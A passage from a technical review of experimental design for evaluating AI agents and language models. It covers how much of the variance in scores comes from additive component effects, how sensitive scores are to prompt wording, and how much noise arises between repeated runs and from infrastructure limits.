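Most of this additivity comes from a single factor, tool use. The score measures overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1. It averages 0.204 for the subsets with tool use and 0.043 for those without, and this difference accounts for 86% of the variance. Liu points out that the tool-use block also contains the command for submitting an answer, so agents without the block lack that command as well as the search tool. Among the 16 subsets with tool use, main effects explain only about 37% of the variance.

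The other 63% is a mixture of interactions and noise. Tool use alone scored 0.284 in the first sweep, the highest of all 32 subsets, but averaged 0.233 over ten seeds. The highest of many noisy scores usually drops when it is retested. Scores typically varied by about 0.04 between seeds, as much as the 16 subsets with tool use differed from one another in the first sweep.

The interaction between structured reasoning and reflection also shrank on repetition:

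| Components | First sweep | Average of ten seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 0.284 | 0.233 |
| Tool use, structured reasoning | 0.217 | 0.215 |
| Tool use, reflection | 0.212 | 0.193 |
| All three, predicted by adding | 0.145 | 0.175 |
| All three, measured | 0.271 | 0.220 |

The measured score exceeds the additive prediction by 0.126 in the first sweep but by only 0.045 over ten seeds. A single sweep can therefore exaggerate interactions.

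The best subset also depends on the task and the model. On HotpotQA, the 8B model did better with tool use alone than with all five components (0.233 against 0.177 over ten seeds). On GSM8K, it did best with tool use, structured reasoning and reflection, solving 43% of the problems, compared with 24% for all five components and 22% for tool use alone. On HotpotQA, adding reflection to tool use lowered the 8B model's score by 0.072 in the first sweep and by 0.040 over ten seeds. It raised the 70B model's score by 0.072, from 0.369 to 0.441, but that result comes from a single seed. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored about the same with tool use alone (0.396) as with all five components (0.398).

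### Overlapping components

Similar experiments on newer models suggest that the benefits of components often overlap. *ClawsBench* (2026) tested office-work agents with and without two aids, skill instructions and a "meta" prompt. If we read its figures as gains over an agent with neither aid, the success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro rose by 47 points with skills alone, 54 with the meta prompt alone, and only 50 with both. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern. For the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the gains were 22 and 26 points separately and 39 together, which is fairly close to additive. The stronger models may have reached a ceiling because the remaining tasks were too hard for them even with both aids.

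Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, studied systems that search a collection of documents before GPT-5.1 writes an answer. Eight factors with two to five levels each gave 30,720 configurations. Testing all of them (a full factorial) would have cost over $600,000, so they planned a D-optimal fraction of 242, chosen by an algorithm to make the estimated effects as precise as possible overall.

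The three largest individual improvements in retrieval quality added up to 47%, but a pipeline that combined them improved by only 17%. Across 17 combinations, the median shortfall was 41%. Effects on faithfulness, which measures whether the answer is grounded in the retrieved documents, were much closer to additive. Whether factors interact can therefore depend on which score is measured.

The study also shows how a fractional design can lose its statistical properties when planned runs are lost. The 242 planned runs were just enough to estimate the 232 parameters in a model with all main effects and pairwise interactions. But the researchers dropped 63 runs that used a component that had shown no benefit in a separate test, and another 12 timed out. The remaining 167 runs were too few to estimate the full model.

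Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, ran a full factorial experiment on prompts for the sum "3+2=". They combined seven optional instructions with five correct and five incorrect worked examples to make 8,192 prompts. They scored each prompt by comparing the probability the model assigned to the answer 5 with the probability it assigned to 5 when given only the bare question.

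Main effects alone explained 72% of the variance for Mistral-7B and 77% for GPT-OSS-20B. Liu mistakenly attributes these figures to a model with pairwise interactions. Lauziere and colleagues read the probabilities directly from the models, so there was no sampling noise, and the remaining quarter or so of the variance must come from interactions. For instance, two incorrect examples together usually did less damage than the sum of their separate effects.

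### Interactions between scaffolds and models

Interactions between scaffolds and models can change how the models rank. In *Just a Wrapper?* (2026), Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. On GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, any two models had only a 58% chance of keeping their order when the scaffold changed, where 50% would mean the rankings were unrelated. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, the rankings mostly stayed the same.

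After adjusting for price and benchmark, Gundlach and colleagues found that scaffolds explained more of the variation than models did. But most of the scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, so the effects of scaffold and benchmark are partly aliased in the leaderboard data. A designed experiment could separate them. Some of the changes in model rankings between scaffolds may also be noise. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, GPT-4o tied with one Claude model under one scaffold, tied with another Claude model under a second, and came last under a third, though each combination of model and scaffold attempted only 15 tasks, so a single task changed the score by almost 7 percentage points.

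In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) instead ran a balanced experiment. They tested five open-weight models in each of five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, with three seeds, for 8,025 attempts. In a balanced design, the variance splits exactly into parts for the model, the scaffold, their interaction and the differences between repeated runs. The scaffold and its interaction with the model together accounted for about a quarter of the variance, so the interaction alone accounted for less. Even so, no scaffold was best for every model and task.

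In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and in three scaffolds, and scored over 60,000 answers. Scaffolds explained only 0.5% of the variance, but their average effects hid large differences between models. One scaffold splits a question into parts for separate model calls and often drops the multiple-choice options. On a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), this scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

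The 0.5% and the quarter are not directly comparable, because Gringras divides up the variance of individual answers, which includes differences in difficulty between questions, while Wang and colleagues first average over all the tasks in a domain. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) also analyses individual results, and attributes 33% of the variance to task difficulty and another 26% to differences between benchmarks. The 1 − *a* rule applies only to variance between configurations' true scores, so an evaluator should remove task differences and noise before using it.

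### What a balanced design would gain

Under the 1 − *a* rule, the variance from a large Latin hypercube or similarly balanced design is 1 − *a* times the variance from random sampling. The next table applies this rule to the experiments above. The last column, calculated from unrounded values, shows how many times as many configurations random sampling would require to estimate the average equally well.

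| Experiment | Additive share | Variance left | Random configurations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, 70B model, all 32 subsets | 98% | 2% | 56 times as many |
| *ClawsBench*, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 97% | 3% | 39 times |
| Zhang and colleagues, three tools | 96% | 4% | 28 times |
| Liu, 8B model, all 32 subsets | 92% | 8% | 12 times |
| Lauziere and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B | 77% | 23% | 4.3 times |
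| Lauziere and colleagues, Mistral-7B | 72% | 28% | 3.6 times |
| *ClawsBench*, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66% | 34% | 3.0 times |
| *ClawsBench*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 36% | 2.7 times |
| Liu, 8B model, 16 subsets with tool use | 37% | 63% | 1.6 times |

These are rough guides because the rule is for large designs, and some of the experiments have only four or eight configurations. Noise also counts as non-additive here, so the true additive shares are probably higher, especially in the last row.

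Still, the two rows for Liu's 8B model show that the additive share depends heavily on which levels the evaluator includes. It is 92% if half the agents lack the tools they need, and 37% if all of them have tools. Much of the gain in the first case doesn't require a sophisticated design, because giving tools to exactly half of the tested agents would remove 86% of the variance.

The gains apply only to the average over configurations, and they are negligible if the evaluator draws a new configuration for every run, as in the earlier budget example.

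### Why the best configuration can still depend on interactions

The additive share is an average over the whole grid, including many configurations that nobody would choose. The few good configurations usually have the same levels of the most important factors, so the large main effects cancel out when we compare these configurations. Which one is best then depends on small main effects and interactions.

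Liu's results for the two Llama models on HotpotQA illustrate this if we treat model size as a sixth factor. Main effects account for 90% of the variance across the 64 configurations, and the interaction between tool use and model size accounts for another 7%. Everything else, including noise, makes up the remaining 3%. But whether to add reflection to an agent with tools depends on that 3%, because reflection lowers the small model's score and raises the large one's.

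Choosing settings by their main effects alone often gives a score close to the best. For the 8B model on HotpotQA, this method selects tool use with structured reasoning and reflection, which averaged 0.220 over ten seeds, not clearly worse than the 0.233 for tool use alone. In the Lean experiment, it selects all three tools, which score 60.5 against 62.0 for the best combination, a difference that could be chance. The loss can be much larger when an interaction reverses a large effect. The scaffold that splits questions into parts lowers safety scores by 7.3 points on average, so an evaluator who relied on the average would miss that it improves Llama 4's sycophancy score.

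Another option is to add one component at a time, but this search can stop too early when components interact. The published scores contradict Liu's claim that the search would get stuck at tool use alone on GSM8K. Adding reflection to tool use raises the share of problems solved from 22% to 33%, and then adding structured reasoning raises it to 43%, the best result.

A sensible compromise is to screen many factors with a balanced fraction, fix the ones with large effects, and run a full factorial on the few that remain. The second stage needs more tasks and seeds per configuration because the differences between configurations are smaller.

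### Screening 15 prompt components in 21 runs

Standard fractional factorials switch on about half of the factors in each configuration. This is a problem for prompts, since a model may not follow seven or eight extra instructions at once. *TCARD* (Xie, Lekivetz and Deng, 2026) develops designs in which every configuration has the same small number of active components. Its algorithm evens out how often each component appears, as far as possible, and how often each pair appears together. A parameter controls the balance between these two aims, and a small pilot experiment can help choose its value.

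The case study had 15 candidate instructions for GSM8K, such as "Think through this step by step." Each prompt contained exactly three of them, which gives 455 possible prompts, and each design tested 21. Llama 3.1 8B attempted the same 200 problems with every prompt. A design's 21 prompts contain at most 63 of the 105 pairs of instructions, so at least 42 pairs never appear together. Screening with so few prompts requires assuming that the instructions' effects are mostly additive.

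Xie and colleagues compared three tuned versions of their design with six alternatives, including a random one. With all three tuned designs, they identified two harmful instructions: setting up equations and organising the information in a table. With two of the three, they also identified step-by-step thinking and solving each part separately as helpful. The models fitted to the tuned designs explained 84% to 95% of the variance in the scores they were fitted to, but this is weak evidence. A model with 15 coefficients would explain about 70% of the variance in 21 scores of pure noise, and the model fitted to the random design explained 84%.

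Tests on new problems are more informative. For each design, the researchers built one prompt from the three instructions with the best estimated effects and another from the three with the worst. With no extra instructions, the model solved about 83% of the problems. The prompts predicted to be harmful lowered that share by 4 to 7 points for eight of the nine designs, and the exception was one of the tuned designs. The best of the prompts predicted to be helpful raised it by 1.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6. The helpful prompts from another tuned design and from the random design each raised it by 1.1 points.

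The experiment therefore shows that 21 runs can reveal instructions that do serious harm, but not that the new designs find better prompts than a random selection would. Xie and colleagues argue that the random design was lucky, since its data gave little reason to trust its ranking. Their explanation is plausible, but one random design is not enough to test it.

### Covering arrays

Covering arrays aim to provide pairwise coverage, like the YASA and ICPL samples described earlier, with as few configurations as possible. Each pair of levels has to occur at least once, but the pairs don't have to occur equally often as they do in an orthogonal array, so covering arrays can be very small. If a prompt could contain any number of the 15 instructions, seven prompts would be enough to test every pair of instructions with both present, each present without the other, and both absent.

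In *Using Combinatorial Optimization to Design a High quality LLM Solution*, Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2024) used a covering array to test a system that summarises computer code. The factors included the model, the temperature, several prompt options and whether the system saw the programmer's comments. They gave about 200,000 combinations, but 13 configurations were enough to include every pair of settings from different factors. This made human evaluation feasible, with about 30 code samples for each configuration. The software that builds the array also accepts constraints, so it can leave out impossible or pointless combinations.

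The number of levels sets a lower limit on the size of a covering array. In the illustration with 4,000 configurations, the 20 prompt wordings and five temperatures form 100 pairs, so the array needs at least 100 configurations, which is the whole budget. Grouping similar wordings would lower this minimum.

A covering array is a good way to look for failures that two settings cause together. If a certain pair makes the system fail on 10% of tasks, 30 tasks have a 96% chance of including at least one failure. But the evaluator will not immediately know which pair is responsible, because each configuration in the 15-factor plan contains 105 pairs. Rare failures and failures that require three particular settings can still go unnoticed.

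Covering arrays are less suitable for measuring effects. Some pairs occur only once, so their interactions are aliased with many others. Ackerman and colleagues note that comparing the scores in the plan identifies the best of the tested combinations but gives no information about the untested ones. They suggest fitting a statistical model to learn which factors matter most, but with 13 configurations this requires assuming that nearly all interactions are negligible.

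## Measurements of smoothness across prompts and other settings

Factorial experiments show whether the effects of different settings add up. An emulator with a distance-based kernel relies instead on nearby configurations having similar scores. This is plausible for token budgets but less so for prompts, where a missing colon could change the score more than a rewritten paragraph. Most attempts to measure smoothness in AI systems have focused on prompts.

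### How smoothness relates to the kernel

A simple measure of smoothness uses triples of configurations, each a small step from the one before. A triple is monotone if the score rises at both steps or falls at both. Three unrelated scores have six possible orders, two of which are monotone, so a third of triples would be monotone by chance.

Autocorrelation is the correlation between the scores of configurations a given distance apart. On a smooth surface, it is high for close pairs and falls gradually with distance. If the kernel is stationary, the autocorrelation of the true scores is the kernel. *Revealing Domain-Spatiality Patterns for Configuration Tuning* (2026), a study of software settings, classifies a surface as fairly smooth if the autocorrelation between neighbours is at least 0.5, and as highly rugged if it is 0.2 or less.

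Noise can make a smooth surface look rugged by this measure. Suppose the true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and each measurement has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The autocorrelation of the measured scores then cannot exceed 4/(4 + 12.5), or 0.24.

The semivariogram separates noise from ruggedness. It is half the average squared difference between the scores of pairs at distance *d*:

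γ(*d*) = ½ × average of (*y*<sub>i</sub> − *y*<sub>j</sub>)²

For a Gaussian process with a stationary kernel *K* and independent noise, this equals

γ(*d*) = noise variance + τ²(1 − *K*(*d*))

In the earlier temperature example, the noise variance was 12.5, τ² was 100 and the length-scale was 0.3. The semivariogram would start at 12.5 for very close pairs, reach about 52 at a distance of 0.3, and level off at 112.5. An evaluator can estimate the noise variance from the curve's starting value, τ² from its total rise and the length-scale from how quickly it rises.

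### Monotone triples among prompt formats

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) studies format changes that keep a prompt's meaning, such as different separators or capital letters. In an extreme case, removing two colons raised accuracy on one task from 4% to 83%. Among ten randomly chosen formats, the median gap between the best and the worst was 7.5 points. The models tested, which included Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, are now several generations old.

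To test for smoothness, the researchers sampled 300 triples of formats for each of 24 tasks and measured each format's accuracy on 250 questions. A triple was monotone if accuracy only rose or only fell from the first format to the third, which would happen by chance about one third of the time. The share of monotone triples was 32.4% for multiple-choice tasks and 33.6% for the others. The researchers concluded that searching for better formats through small changes may not work well.

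Noise could also explain this result. Accuracy on 250 questions has a standard error of up to about 3 points, which can easily reverse the order of two similar formats. Even if the surface were perfectly additive, only half of the triples would be monotone when one step changes the separator and the next changes the capitalisation, because their effects are equally likely to have the same or opposite signs.

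We can calculate how noise lowers that half. Let *D* be the typical true change at each step and *e* the standard error of each score. If the effects add up and everything is normally distributed, the expected share of monotone triples is

½ − arcsin(*e*²/(*D*² + 2*e*²))/π

Sclar and colleagues used the same questions in the same order for every format, so differences in question difficulty cancel when two formats are compared. The remaining noise comes from questions on which results differ between the two formats. If results differ on 10% of the questions, the standard error of a difference is about 2 points, compared with 4.5 points if each format had a separate set of questions.

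| Typical true change per step | Monotone share, separate questions | Monotone share, same questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 34% | 37% |
| 2 points | 36% | 42% |
| 5 points | 43% | 48% |

With several thousand triples, the chance error in the observed shares is probably about 1 point. Using the same questions therefore answers much of the objection about noise, at least for steps of 2 points or more.

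Ties complicate the comparison because the test required scores to rise or fall strictly, and two formats can easily get the same number of questions right out of 250. If 5% of pairs tie, chance would make only about 28% of triples monotone, and the observed 33% would then suggest a little smoothness. Triples that change the same feature twice, such as from one separator to a second and then a third, also move the expected share of monotone triples toward one third. The experiment is good evidence against large effects that add up, but it can't rule out modest smoothness.

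Another of their experiments gives more direct evidence of interactions. They tested 500 formats on 31 tasks with Llama-2-7B and compared the accuracies of formats with different values of a single feature. On 43% of tasks, at least two separators had clearly different accuracies, meaning that the middle halves of their distributions did not overlap. Capitalisation made such a difference on only 3% of tasks, but changing it in a particular format could still change accuracy a lot, so its effect seems to depend mostly on the rest of the format.

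### Correlation between prompts with similar meanings

Researchers usually measure the distance between differently worded prompts with an embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors (lists of numbers). The cosine distance between two vectors is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

Hintze (2025), in *Characterizing Fitness Landscape Structures in Prompt Engineering*, used this approach with Llama 3.2 models that looked for errors in short statements. One set of 1,024 prompts covered every combination of ten kinds of error that the model could be told to look for, a full factorial design with ten on/off factors. Autocorrelation fell smoothly with distance, as it would if similar lists of errors led to similar scores.

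A second set contained 1,000 prompts from an algorithm that favoured wordings unlike the earlier ones. Here the autocorrelation was low for the closest pairs, peaked at a distance of around 0.3, and then fell. The model and the task were the same, so the measured smoothness depended on how the prompts were generated.

Hintze also simulated someone improving a bad prompt in small steps. Starting from the worst prompts in the first set, steps of at most 0.063 were enough to reach an accuracy of 61%. In the second set, accuracy stayed near 9% until the simulation allowed steps of 0.4 to 0.5. Hintze attributes this to ruggedness, but part of the reason may be that the closest two prompts in the second set were 0.102 apart, so a search with smaller steps could not move to another prompt. Like a maximin design, the second set has few close pairs, so any estimate of short-distance correlation from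 it is uncertain.

Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, measured semivariograms for prompts on three benchmarks, with DeepSeek-V3.1 as the model. They fitted an exponential kernel, *K*(*d*) = exp(−*d*/*a*), where the range *a* is the length-scale. The table shows the fitted correlation between the true accuracies of two prompts.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Range | Correlation at distance 0.1 | Correlation at distance 0.3 |
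|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing financial formulas | 85 | 0.174 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Operating apps as an agent | 58 | 0.180 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Labelling financial terms | 96 | 0.663 | 0.86 | 0.64 |

Zhu and colleagues describe the range as the distance at which accuracies become effectively uncorrelated, but under their formula the correlation at that distance is 0.37.

The squared correlation is the fraction of the variance in one prompt's score that a noiseless score for another prompt would remove. For prompts at distance 0.3, this is 41% on the labelling task but only about 3% on the formula task. On the formula task, an emulator would need a score from a much closer prompt to make a useful prediction.

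Zhu and colleagues took these prompts from optimisation runs rather than a designed sample, and used only prompts that had been among the best two at some stage. Later prompts were often edited versions of earlier ones. Close pairs may therefore have similar accuracies partly because both prompts passed the same selection. The ranges may not apply to prompts that ordinary users write, and they can't be compared directly with Hintze's distances, which were computed with a different embedding model.

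### How much of the variation comes from scoring

Some apparent sensitivity to prompts arises because the scoring method fails to recognise correct answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. When they scored the open model Gemma-2 on school science questions by the probability it assigned to each answer option, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model wrote its answers freely and another language model judged them, the standard deviation was half a point.

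Model rankings also became more stable. Among four open models on the same benchmark, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. A language-model judge is not always necessary, because a carefully written program that recognised equivalent expressions gave similarly stable results on a mathematics benchmark.

The results of Sclar and colleagues also depended on the scoring method. When an answer had to begin with the exact expected text, 24% of small format changes moved accuracy by at least 5 points. When the correct option only had to have the highest probability, 11% did. Probability scoring was more stable in that study but less stable in the study by Hua and colleagues, so neither method can account for all of the variation.

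A stable average can hide changes on individual questions. Hua and colleagues had people check a sample of answers and found that only 73% of questions got the same verdict under all 12 templates. On the difficult science benchmark GPQA Diamond, the figure was 52%. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), editing the prompt changed GPT-4o-mini's results on 10 of 42 test items, improving six and worsening four. Re-running an unchanged prompt altered only one result, so randomness probably does not explain most of the changes. In such cases the surface is nearly flat for an evaluator who wants the average, but one looking for failures should still try several wordings, since each exposes different failures.

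Using a language model as a judge does not always remove the variation. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, wrote ten variants of each of 12,000 instructions and had a judge score the responses from 1 to 100. Scores still varied between variants, especially for instructions with low average scores. Some variants changed more than the wording, because they added irrelevant material or made the request vaguer. Each variant also got only one response, so some of the variation is run-to-run noise. The lower variation among high scores may be partly a ceiling effect.

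There is also some evidence that sensitivity has a cause inside the models. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) found that, in models with up to 4 billion parameters, the internal representations of prompts with the same meaning move further apart from layer to layer, and that forcing them together reduced sensitivity. This experiment is more convincing than the paper's mathematical argument, which gives only an upper limit on how much the output can change and relies on an approximation that is accurate only when the representations are close together.

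### Wording effects on frontier models in 2026

On questions with a definite answer, prompt wording often has little effect on recent frontier models' accuracy. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave models 1,037 questions from law school admission tests with three very different prompts. GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8%, and Claude Opus 4 between 97.8% and 98.0%. Both models scored so close to 100% that no prompt could have raised their scores much.

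Scores had more room to vary on other tests. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tried five phrasings of legal multiple-choice questions with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.6 and Amazon's Nova Pro, and accuracy varied by 0.5 to 3.7 points. *CombEval* (2026) asked models to solve counting problems in two equivalent wordings. Requiring both answers to be correct lowered GPT-5.5's score by only 0.76%, while weaker models' scores fell more.

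The pattern is less clear on medical images. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave very consistent answers across prompts in one experiment, but in another the older open model Qwen-2 VL was slightly more consistent than either.

Prompt changes that go beyond wording can still have large effects. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.4 classified 83 of 154 legal texts correctly with a standard prompt that included worked examples, and 143 with a simpler prompt that had none. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did well with the standard prompt, so the effect was an interaction between the model and the prompt format.

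Scores on open-ended tasks can be sensitive even to small changes in wording. *AlienBench* (Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, 2026) asked models to describe an alien creature, and judges counted how many of ten features differed from those of Earth animals. Across six similar wordings, the average count ranged from 3.8 to 6.6 for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 2.1 to 5.1 for GPT-6 Astra. Most of the wordings had only ten responses per model, but noise alone would typically produce a range of about 1 point.

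Two wordings counted as stable if they ranked the models almost identically and their scores differed by at most 1 point on average. Only one of the 15 pairs met both conditions. Similar phrases may still lead to similar scores, although six wordings are too few to be sure. Averaged over all ten models, the two wordings that mentioned "a planet other than Earth" scored 6.5 and 5.5, while the four that said "another planet" or used the word "alien" scored between 4.1 and 4.6.

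### Token budget, temperature and context length

Ordered factors have a natural distance between levels, and there is good reason to expect the average score to change smoothly with one of them, token budget. A single task may have a sharp threshold, since an agent that needs 3 million tokens to finish will fail with 2 million and may succeed with 4 million. But thresholds differ between tasks, and in an average over 200 tasks each task adds a step of only half a percentage point.

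The UK AI Security Institute found that models could complete longer cybersecurity tasks with larger budgets, which is consistent with this pattern. If task length grew steadily between the two budgets tested, each doubling of the budget let models complete tasks about 57% longer. However, two budgets are too few to show that the growth was steady, and the HealthBench scores plateaued.

A plateau next to a steep rise is a problem for a stationary kernel, but the evaluator can reduce it by using a logarithmic scale and testing several budgets in the range where scores are still rising.

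Token budget does not always need to be a factor in the design. If the agent doesn't know its budget, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens also shows whether the agent would have finished within 1 million or 10 million, so one set of long runs gives the success rate at every budget up to that limit. This doesn't work if the agent knows its budget and plans accordingly.

Switching reasoning off may cause an abrupt drop in accuracy. Ku found that turning off the thinking phase of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 lowered accuracy by up to 8 points, mainly on logical reasoning. This compares only two settings, so it doesn't show how accuracy changes between them.

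Temperature can also cause a jump, as *Instrumenting Failure* found between 0 and 0.2. It is safer to treat temperature 0 as a separate category and use a smooth kernel only for higher values. Context length, the amount of text in the model's input, is certain to have at least one threshold, because a model cannot read text beyond its maximum.

### Ruggedness in configurable software

In ordinary software, the effect of one setting on performance can depend on the others. Huang, Mao and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Performance Analysis for Configurable Software Systems*, measured over 86 million configurations of the compiler LLVM, the web server Apache and the database SQLite, with ten runs of each. Performance was only weakly correlated, even between configurations that differed in a single option. One LLVM option improved performance in about half of the combinations of other settings and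 worsened it in the rest.

On average, between 2.6% and 4.2% of configurations were local optima, meaning that no single change would improve them. If performance were unrelated between neighbouring configurations, a system with 20 on/off options would have about 4.8%. The surfaces still may not be close to random, because many options had little effect, and small measurement errors are enough to create local optima among configurations with almost equal performance.

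The surfaces were still difficult to predict. Huang and colleagues trained two kinds of model on 1% of the configurations (at least 17,000 for each system and workload), and the models explained only 53% and 55% of the variance in the rest. Predictions were worse for workloads with more local optima. Simple individual options therefore don't guarantee that an emulator will work for an AI evaluator with 100 noisy configurations.

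### Smooth kernels and random wordings

A smooth kernel is reasonable for token budget on a logarithmic scale, and for temperature above 0, if the first batch of runs shows no sign of a jump. For prompts, it helps to separate changes of strategy, such as including worked examples or asking for a particular answer format, from changes of wording. These strategy choices can have a large effect, so they should be categorical factors in the design.

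The remaining differences in wording are usually better treated as a random sample from a population. The model is then

*Y* = *f*(*x*) + *u*<sub>w</sub> + *ε*

where *x* now leaves out the wording, and *u*<sub>w</sub> is a random effect of wording *w* with an average of zero and standard deviation ω. This requires one unknown, ω, instead of a separate effect for each wording or a correlation for each pair. If some wordings work much better with certain tools or models, the evaluator can add a second random effect for those combinations.

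The choice of wordings adds a standard error of ω/√*k* to an average over *k* random wordings. If ω is 3 points, this error is 1.3 points with five wordings, 0.7 with 20 and 0.3 with 100. New wordings cost almost nothing compared with the runs, so an evaluator who tests 100 configurations can use a new wording for each one. The wording effect then acts as extra noise in the emulator. With the noise variance of 12.5 and τ² of 100 from the earlier example, the nugget would rise from 0.125 to 0.215.

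To estimate ω, the evaluator has to test several wordings with all other settings fixed and subtract the noise variance from the variance between their scores. If little variance remains, as is likely for frontier models on questions with definite answers, one wording may be enough to estimate the average score.

The results apply only to the population of wordings that was sampled. Real users' prompts, paraphrases from a language model and prompts selected by an optimisation run can differ in average score and variability, so the evaluator should sample from the kind of prompts that the system will receive in use.

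Someone searching for the best prompt has more reason to try a kernel based on embeddings, because random effects can't distinguish between untested wordings. The first batch should include some close pairs, and its semivariogram should be clearly lower at short distances than at long ones. Even then, a model that predicts well on average may still guide the search poorly. *Evaluating Useful Surrogate Models for Configuration Tuning Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared the accuracy of software performance models with how well they reproduced features of the real surface, such as its ruggedness. Only 29% of the comparisons showed at least a moderate positive correlation. The evaluator should therefore test the most promising prompts directly on new tasks before choosing one.

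## Measurements of noise and dependence between runs

Repeating a run of a deterministic simulator adds no information, but an AI system's result can differ each time. The number of repeats worth running depends on how much the results vary and whether errors in different runs are related. Averaging over more runs reduces independent errors, but not an error that all the runs share.

### How much identical runs differ

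Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three open-weight models on the 500 software-repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They used two scaffolds and two temperatures, and ran each of the 12 configurations ten times on every task, for 60,000 runs. Each configuration's highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. A new agent that scores 2 or 3 points above an old one in a single run may therefore be no better.

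One of the models, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of the tasks on average in the R2E-Gym scaffold. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. Its ten scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If results on different tasks vary independently, this implies an average run-to-run variance of 500 × 0.015², or 0.11, for a single task. The total variance of a pass-or-fail score with an average of 34.4% is 0.344 × 0.656, or 0.23. So about half of the variance comes from differences between repeated attempts at the same task, and the other half from differences in task difficulty. For Devstral-2 in the other scaffold, only about a quarter comes from repeated attempts by the same calculation.

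Scores on a single task can vary much more between runs than a benchmark average does. On one office task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), the same Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) studied this variation by giving coding agents the same task hundreds of times. The agent had to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and the score was the chance that the finished program ranks a late flight above a punctual one.

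Each of six pairings of an agent and a model ran 52 times. The typical standard deviation between runs of the same pairing was 0.0107, larger than the spread of 0.0095 between the six averages. If two pairings were compared using three runs each, the weaker one would come out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Telling the agents apart reliably would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. Retraining a finished program changed its score by only about 0.0002, so nearly all the variation between runs came from the agents writing different programs.

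A benchmark with many tasks needs fewer repeats because the variation partly averages out. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite a power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues in which about nine runs of SWE-bench Verified are enough to detect a gain of 2 points. Detecting a gain of 1 point takes about 36 runs, because halving the effect quadruples the number needed.

### Noise at temperature 0

A model at temperature 0 can give different answers to the same prompt, although in theory it should always give the same one. Computers round numbers, so a sum can depend slightly on the order of the additions. A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change that order. If the two most likely next words have almost equal probabilities, the rounding can determine which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

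Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that 1,000 identical requests at temperature 0 produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. The next words were "Queens, New York" in 992 answers and "New York City" in the other eight. With software that fixes the order in which numbers are added, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, this software took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

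Rounding can also affect scores. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran small models at temperature 0 with 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Across these combinations, the score of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9.2 points on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems. Deciding every problem by coin toss would give about the same standard deviation. On the 500 problems of MATH500, it was 1.0 point. Calculating with 32-bit numbers removed almost all of the variation, but evaluators of hosted models usually can't choose the precision.

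Lowering the temperature to 0 did not make the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested more consistent. Across six comparisons, the standard deviation at temperature 0 was never smaller than at the recommended temperature. In one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview also solved 20.4% of tasks at temperature 0, compared with 31.4% at the recommended temperature. Setting the temperature to 0 to reduce noise may therefore worsen an agent's performance without making the measurement more precise.

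### Memory limits, time limits and judges

Coding agents usually work inside a container, a sealed-off environment with limited memory and processing power. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* (Segato, 2026) reports Anthropic's experiments with these limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The experiments varied the resources and kept the model, scaffold and tasks the same. Under the strictest setting, which shut down any container that exceeded its recommended memory even briefly, the infrastructure error rate was 5.8%. It fell to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources and to 0.5% with no limit.

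The success rate rose by 6 points between the strictest setting and no limit, with most of the increase above the threefold level. Up to that level, the extra resources mainly prevented accidental crashes, and the score did not clearly change. Beyond it, agents could use methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large data-science packages, so the test became easier. The memory limit is therefore partly a source of noise and partly a factor that the evaluator should fix and report. It matters less on some benchmarks, such as SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by only 1.5 points.

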